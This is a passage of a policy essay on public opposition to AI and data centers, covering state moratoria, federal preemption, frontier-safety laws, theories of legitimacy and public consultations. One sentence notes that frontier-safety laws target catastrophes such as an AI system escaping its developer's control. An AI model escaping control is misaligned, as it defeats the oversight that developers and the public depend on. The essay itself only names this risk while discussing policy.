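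A bipartisan bill to speed up permits shows how complaints can conflict. Environmentalists call it a giveaway to the industry because they expect it to help companies build gas-powered data centers (Chow, 2026, *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*). But if the Texas model is right, new gas plants near data centers would also hold down household electricity bills. A senator who votes for the bill to protect ratepayers could anger people who worry about air quality.

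ION Analytics, NCEL (a network of environmental legislators) and the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) describe measures states have taken to address other complaints. FSU College of Law's *Data Centers and Infrastructure* describes how Florida has treated secrecy.

| Complaint | Measure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax breaks | Arizona paused its data center tax credits | The pause lasts three years |
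| Water use | Minnesota requires aquifer tests, and conservation by heavy users | It applies to new data centers |
| Residents have no say | Pennsylvania requires local approval before it issues state permits | A council may approve what residents oppose |
| Secret negotiations | Florida legislators considered limits on nondisclosure agreements | They narrowed those provisions before passing the bill |
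| AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children | Almost nothing in state data center bills | |

The last row shows the largest gap. Bernard notes that dislike of AI motivates some activists, but that state data center bills almost never mention AI. This makes sense for a law about buildings, since a water rule should apply equally to a data center that trains AI and one that stores bank records. States can regulate AI in other laws, but in Florida the data center bill advanced while a separate bill on governing AI stalled.

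### Federal efforts to override the states

Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state and local AI rules for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, so it never became law. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the provision would also have prevented towns from restricting data centers. But the group opposes the Republicans who voted for it, and a court might have treated zoning as regulating land rather than AI.

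President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. The draft was supposed to leave states most of their powers over data centers and child safety. That exception would protect the rules that residents near a proposed data center care about most, but it would do less for people worried about privacy or jobs.

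An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the states. California's law on the most powerful AI systems is in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The best argument for federal control is that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for the same product. National law has helped a new technology before, as when the Locomotive Act of 1861 limited hostile local tolls. But that Act replaced local rules with a national one, whereas the House's 2025 provision would have removed state rules for ten years without setting a federal standard. Since most Americans want more regulation of AI, it would be hard to present that provision as a response to their complaint.

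States can override local governments too. A Louisiana bill on AI safety would have put AI rules under state control and barred local governments from making their own, according to LegiPlex's *Louisiana Senate Bill SB474* (2026).

### Do frontier-safety laws address the public's complaints?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate companies that develop frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose systems. SB 53 requires these companies to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York will require similar plans from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

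These laws are mainly about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. They mostly don't address the complaints people bring to council meetings, because they do not lower electricity bills, save jobs or give residents more notice of a data center. They are closer to the concerns of groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which are also part of the opposition to AI.

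This mismatch does not necessarily count against the laws. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before most of the rise in opposition to data centers, so the law is very unlikely to be based on a misdiagnosis of that backlash. Governments also have to deal with dangers that few people have noticed. Residents can see construction sites and read their utility bills, but they cannot tell whether a company's newest model has behaved dangerously in testing. The reporting rules give officials some of that information and restrict companies fairly little, so the charge of overregulation is also weak.

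Officials would be mistaken to offer these laws as their answer to the data center backlash. The laws might reassure some people, as the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests, but would not satisfy someone who objects to the noise or thinks the town gave away too much land.

### Are moratoria overregulation?

By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced bills to pause data center construction, up from 11 in March. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which covers hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that big technology companies use. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* reports that local bans and restrictions have blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects. Some of those projects may still go ahead or move elsewhere, so that figure may overstate what the country has lost.

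Critics who call moratoria overregulation can point to evidence that data centers have so far done little harm to household bills or water supplies nationally. A moratorium also stops good projects along with bad ones. Maine's legislature voted to ban data centers until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for a $550 million project on old industrial land in the town of Jay. Mills then signed a narrower law that excluded data centers from state business development programs, which addressed the complaint about subsidies without stopping anyone from building.

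A moratorium can also cover data centers for banking and photo storage, which more people supported than opposed in the ITIF poll. The law firm WilmerHale expects companies to sue over state laws that impose unusual burdens on data centers, including higher utility rates (*State Regulation of Data Centers*, 2026). Some of those burdens are fair, because a customer that uses as much power as a city imposes unusual costs.

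The case against calling these pauses overregulation depends on what officials know and how long the pause lasts. National averages for water use don't show whether a town with one small reservoir can supply a data center. A council that gets a few weeks' notice of a project may have no rules on noise, water or what happens if the owner abandons the building, and it cannot easily impose them after construction. A six-month delay is short compared with the decades the building is meant to last. Hostility toward the industry is an unlikely explanation for Texas's decision to halt new connections to its grid pending an audit, since the state gives data centers more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks.

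A restriction can be popular even if the harms do not justify it. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centers. A ban in one city is much like an ordinary zoning decision, since cities exclude many legal businesses and a developer can build elsewhere. A statewide ban is harder to defend because it also binds towns that want a data center, as Jay did. A federal law that prevented towns from refusing data centers would also take the decision away from them.

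A short local pause on construction is usually a reasonable precaution if it has a specific purpose. It becomes overregulation if officials keep renewing it without learning anything, or if they use it to calm people whose real objection is to AI's effects on work or children, which the pause does not change.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced is meant to avoid the second problem. It would halt data center construction until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections, which many opponents want. But Congress has struggled to pass even a bill about electricity costs, so the halt could last for years.

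## What does misdiagnosis do to the legitimacy of AI policy?

A government that misreads why people object risks turning ordinary disagreement into distrust. People can dislike a decision and still accept that the government had the right to make it. A resident who loses a fair vote on a data center may grumble for years and do nothing more. If the council settled the deal in secret, the same resident is more likely to sue, or to disbelieve what the council says about the next project.

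### Two meanings of legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean a government's legal and moral right to make a rule, or the public's belief that it has that right. Opinion polls can measure only the belief. Either can exist without the other. Victorian magistrates had clear legal power to fine the same parents repeatedly for not vaccinating their children, but many of those parents never accepted that power.

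People can believe in a government's right to rule because its procedures are fair or because its results are good. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated "input" legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect what people want, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. This finding about local police and courts may not fully carry over to a national law on AI.

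Misdiagnosis can damage belief from either source. If residents object to secret negotiations and officials answer with facts about cooling systems, the original problem remains, and the answer may come across as disrespectful. When Doug Burgum said that opposition to data centers was not "organic and local", he implied that residents' objections were not their own. No poll seems to have measured whether such remarks reduce trust, but Tyler's findings suggest they would.

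### Resistance as a signal

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean public belief. Abiri starts from the claim that AI systems already exercise power over people, because they rank what people read and screen job applicants. People judge that power partly by how well it works and partly by who authorized it, so even an accurate and safe system could meet resistance.

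A government that considers only performance will put such resistance down to ignorance or irrationality. It will respond with better messaging or a technical fix. Abiri would have it look for something missing from the way the rules were made or applied, and proposes a different remedy for each gap:

| What is missing | What people experience | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | A company writes rules that affect everyone | Make the rules in a legislature, agency or other body that people already accept |
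| Reasons | Nobody can explain a decision | Publish a plain rulebook, a record of changes and the reasons for them |
| A means of challenge | The decision is final | Provide an impartial review that can correct both the decision and the rule |

Some lawmakers already think this way. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people. The law's sponsor, Rodriguez, said in Birkeland's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) that consumers should have access to such decisions and "an opportunity to correct".

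The table leaves out much of what data center opponents say. Someone who objects to noise or a higher electricity bill may accept the council's authority, and an appeals process would not make the data center quieter. If officials treated every complaint as a demand for a say in the decision, they would make a new misdiagnosis. Abiri accepts that performance still matters.

### Does resistance lead to reversals?

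Abiri predicts that governments that ignore these gaps will face "resistance, backlash, regulatory whiplash", and finally AI systems that work but nobody can govern. The main evidence is social media. Platforms made it much easier for people to speak and organize, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules, and governments moved to regulate them.

This analogy does not test the prediction. People may have turned against the platforms because of harms such as harassment, which would be a failure of performance. Billions of people still use them, so the cycle has not reached its last stage. The historical evidence for the prediction is mixed. Resistance forced England to exempt parents who objected to vaccination, but the Poor Law of 1834, which also rested on a misdiagnosis, lasted for decades.

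Colorado's 2024 AI law is one clear case of a reversal in AI policy. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, and a two-year stalemate followed. According to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, a group of business, education and consumer-rights advocates then agreed on a plan to replace the rules before they took effect. The dispute was mainly among organized interests, so it is weak evidence that rules fail because the public rejects the authority behind them.

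Officials can also retreat because they underestimate support for regulation. In its *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), TechEquity accuses California's privacy regulator of arguing that voters did not want restrictions and then weakening its AI rules. TechEquity had commissioned a survey of 1,400 adults and concluded that Californians wanted protection even if it made competing with other countries somewhat harder. The group campaigns for stronger rules, so its account of the regulator's reasoning may be one-sided.

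A better test would compare places that adopted similar AI rules, some after open hearings and some without them. If Abiri is right, the rules adopted after hearings should last longer.

### When the public is wrong

Meeting some public demands would do harm. Suppose residents want their hospital to stop using an AI system that finds cancers its doctors miss. A health department that gave in might become more popular, but patients would die. A majority could also demand something that violates other people's rights.

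Abiri would require public bodies to consider and respond to such demands, either adopting them or justifying the refusal. The Royal Commission on vaccination did something similar when it rejected vaccination opponents' medical claims but accepted some of their grievances. Likewise, a resident who misjudges a data center's effect on bills may still be right that the county gave away too much land.

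Abiri's answer is incomplete, however, because some people will hear good reasons and remain unconvinced. Whether the government should then go ahead depends on its right to rule and on the evidence, so a theory based on public belief cannot settle the question. A legislature may be justified in making AI companies report dangerous incidents even if few voters asked for it. If voters came to resent the rule, the legislature would still have the right to make it, though it would lose some trust.

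### Who gains from fear of AI?

Public fear of AI may come partly from the companies that sell it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes much of the alarm as a moral panic, meaning public outrage that far exceeds the actual harm. In 1972, the sociologist Stanley Cohen described the classic pattern, in which the press exaggerates a minor incident and authorities condemn a marginal group. Laws passed in response often outlast the scare.

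Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses this pattern, because the people raising the alarm include those who run and invest in the companies building the technology. A company that says its software could destroy civilization is also telling investors that the software is powerful. Fear can also justify strict licensing, which a large company can afford more easily than a small rival. Meanwhile, the public focuses less on pollution, working conditions and the use of people's data.

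If this is right, a government that consults a frightened public may partly be hearing the industry's own message. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of something similar, but Luccioni and LaCroix want tougher rules for the industry.

But their paper is theoretical and has no new data on where people's fears come from. A company can profit from a warning that is true, so its motives do not show whether the danger is real. The argument also does not explain the backlash against data centers, which grew in 2026 although expectations of harm from AI barely changed. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves treat the campaigns for data center moratoria as a reaction to real problems, such as strain on power grids and water supplies.

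People use the word "AI" to mean different things. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use, and countries define the term differently in their laws. When people tell a pollster that they want AI regulated, officials can apply the answer to whichever system they already wanted to regulate. Officials would get a more reliable diagnosis by asking people which system they mean.

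Luccioni and LaCroix also recommend teaching the public more about AI, which is close to the deficit model's remedy. They acknowledge that there is little research on whether such lessons calm a moral panic. Their other proposals include better ways to hear from workers, and laws aimed at particular uses of AI.

### Consultation that changes nothing

A government could also try to appear legitimate by holding meetings it plans to ignore. Some evidence suggests that appearances can help. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China saw policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms. This held even for online censorship, and without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal forms did.

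Levidow (2009), in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?*, examined how European governments consulted people about genetically modified crops. In the early 1990s, a German ministry that promoted biotechnology paid for an assessment of herbicide-resistant crops. About 50 people, including opponents, took part. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organizers refused. Under the rules, critics had to prove that a crop was risky, and a failure to show benefits would not count against it.

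The groups also had to comment on long expert reports. They withdrew before the exercise ended, and one of their experts said he had not realized that "you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people". Levidow calls their position a "participation trap". Staying would lend credibility to a process that excluded their main question, but leaving would let the organizers treat them as people who rejected science.

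Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the exercise, later said that the groups had argued about risk when their underlying dispute was over social goals. If he was right, the assessment left out that dispute, because it dealt only with risks and benefits.

Britain held a much larger consultation, *GM Nation?*, in 2003. Several hundred public meetings drew more than 20,000 people, most of them critical of GM crops. An industry coalition said activists had hijacked the process. The organizers ran focus groups that excluded activists, but they removed the sources of the opposing views from the reading material. PABE had found that people judged GM food largely by the institutions behind it, so participants lost information they needed.

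Ministers promised only to take public opinion into account "as far as possible". Some people at the consultation meetings compared official claims about GM crops with those about Iraq's weapons, and wondered whether the government would ignore them again. In March 2004, after the consultation, the government approved one GM maize with conditions, and the manufacturer abandoned the crop within weeks.

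An official public consultation can affect policy, as one did in Denmark. The Danish Board of Technology timed a 1987 conference on gene technology to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Parliament accepted a key recommendation from the conference's panel of ordinary citizens and excluded animals from the national gene technology research program. More than 500 local meetings followed, and regulators later had to answer questions in Parliament about how GM crops would change herbicide use.

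Levidow concludes that such exercises helped to hold governments accountable for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the decision to promote them. That is a demanding standard, since improving a safety rule is still an achievement. Levidow did not measure whether taking part made people trust their governments more. But the cases suggest that people can spot an empty consultation before it starts by asking which decisions are still open and whether anyone has to respond to the recommendations.

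### Public deliberation on AI

One way to consult people about AI is a deliberative poll, which tries to find out what the public would think with more time and information. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced reading material. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The researchers then repeat the survey to see whether anyone's views have changed.

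In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a poll of this kind on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and covered AI in work, health care and housing. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from other causes, such as events in the news. With only 52 participants, the Colorado sample has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

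It is unclear whether the deliberation influenced Colorado's policy. The plan to replace the law came from the governor's working group, whose members represented interested organizations.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also works with AI companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 deliberation in which a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Microsoft and PayPal were among the other companies involved. In a statement published by the lab, Meta's Rob Sherman said the forum let companies draw on considered public views when developing products.

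But the forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build agents, much as the German assessment assumed that farmers would grow herbicide-resistant crops. The companies also sponsored the forum and were free to ignore the answers.

California's effort is closer to government policy. In May 2026 the state invited every resident to take part in a program called Engaged California. An official told Route Fifty, in *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026), that the state would use the responses to develop an AI action plan. The program's questionnaire, *Impact of AI on work* (2026), stayed open for eight weeks, and small-group discussions followed. More than 2,700 people contributed through surveys and live discussions, according to Engaged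 California's *What we heard*.

The state published a report in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support:

- holding AI companies accountable for harm
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

The questionnaire asked about work and the job market, so people seem to have raised concerns beyond the question, although the live discussions may have encouraged this.

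Participants chose to sign up, so their answers may not reflect those of other Californians. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports that the state is using AI to turn the responses into policy recommendations. This helps the state handle a large number of comments, but people who distrust AI may want proof that a person has read theirs.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office says the recommendations will guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53. California passed that law before the consultation began, so it is not evidence that officials listened. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor will decide what happens to most of the recommendations. A fair test would be whether the state publishes a list of the ones it accepted and explains why it rejected the rest.

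*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving deliberation much more power through a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, so the companies could not choose its questions. But Abiri's argument suggests that it would struggle to win acceptance, because people tend to see rules as legitimate when they come from institutions they already know, and no existing political community would have authorized the assembly.

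### One data center, six diagnoses

Suppose a company wants to build a data center in a county of 60,000 people. Officials have negotiated for a year under a nondisclosure agreement. Residents get 12 days' notice of the vote, and 400 come to object. The officials' response will depend on why they think the residents came, and each diagnosis implies a prediction that could prove wrong.

| Diagnosis | What the county would do | What would count against the diagnosis |
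|---|---|---|
| People are misinformed | Send every home accurate figures on bills, water and taxes | People believe the figures and still object |
| Outsiders stirred them up | Find out who paid for the campaign | Most objectors are local and objected before any outside group arrived |
| Neighbors want it somewhere else | Move the site or compensate those nearby | People far from any possible site object just as strongly |
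| The deal is unfair | Make the developer pay for power lines, and drop the tax break | People trust the new terms and still object |
| Residents had no say | Postpone the vote, publish the draft deal and let a residents' panel propose changes | People call the new process fair and object as strongly as before |
| People distrust AI | Ask the state or Congress for rules on AI | People object equally to a data center for bank records |

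The county could test several of these explanations before it votes. It might survey 800 randomly chosen residents and give half of them accurate figures about the project before asking whether they support it. If 65 percent of those who didn't get the figures opposed the data center and 62 percent of those who did also opposed it, ignorance would explain little of the opposition. With 400 people in each half, a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The county would also need to ask whether people believed the figures, because a small gap might mean they distrusted the source.

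Other questions could vary the deal in the same way, for example by offering some people a binding limit on their electricity bills. The survey would probably show that several diagnoses are partly right. If the bill limit cut opposition by 15 points and accurate figures cut it by two, the county would know to address bills first.

The order of events matters too, because residents have good reason to think a consultation is for show if officials have already signed the land deal. The county would then learn little about whether a fair process could have won them over, since it never offered one.

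The survey should also ask separately whether people support the project and whether they think the county is deciding fairly. After a genuine review, some opponents might still dislike the data center but accept the decision, as Tyler's work predicts. A drop in protests would not prove this, because people also stop protesting when they give up. If most residents still opposed the project after seeing accurate figures and a better deal, the council might have the legal right to approve it, but it could no longer attribute their opposition to misunderstanding.
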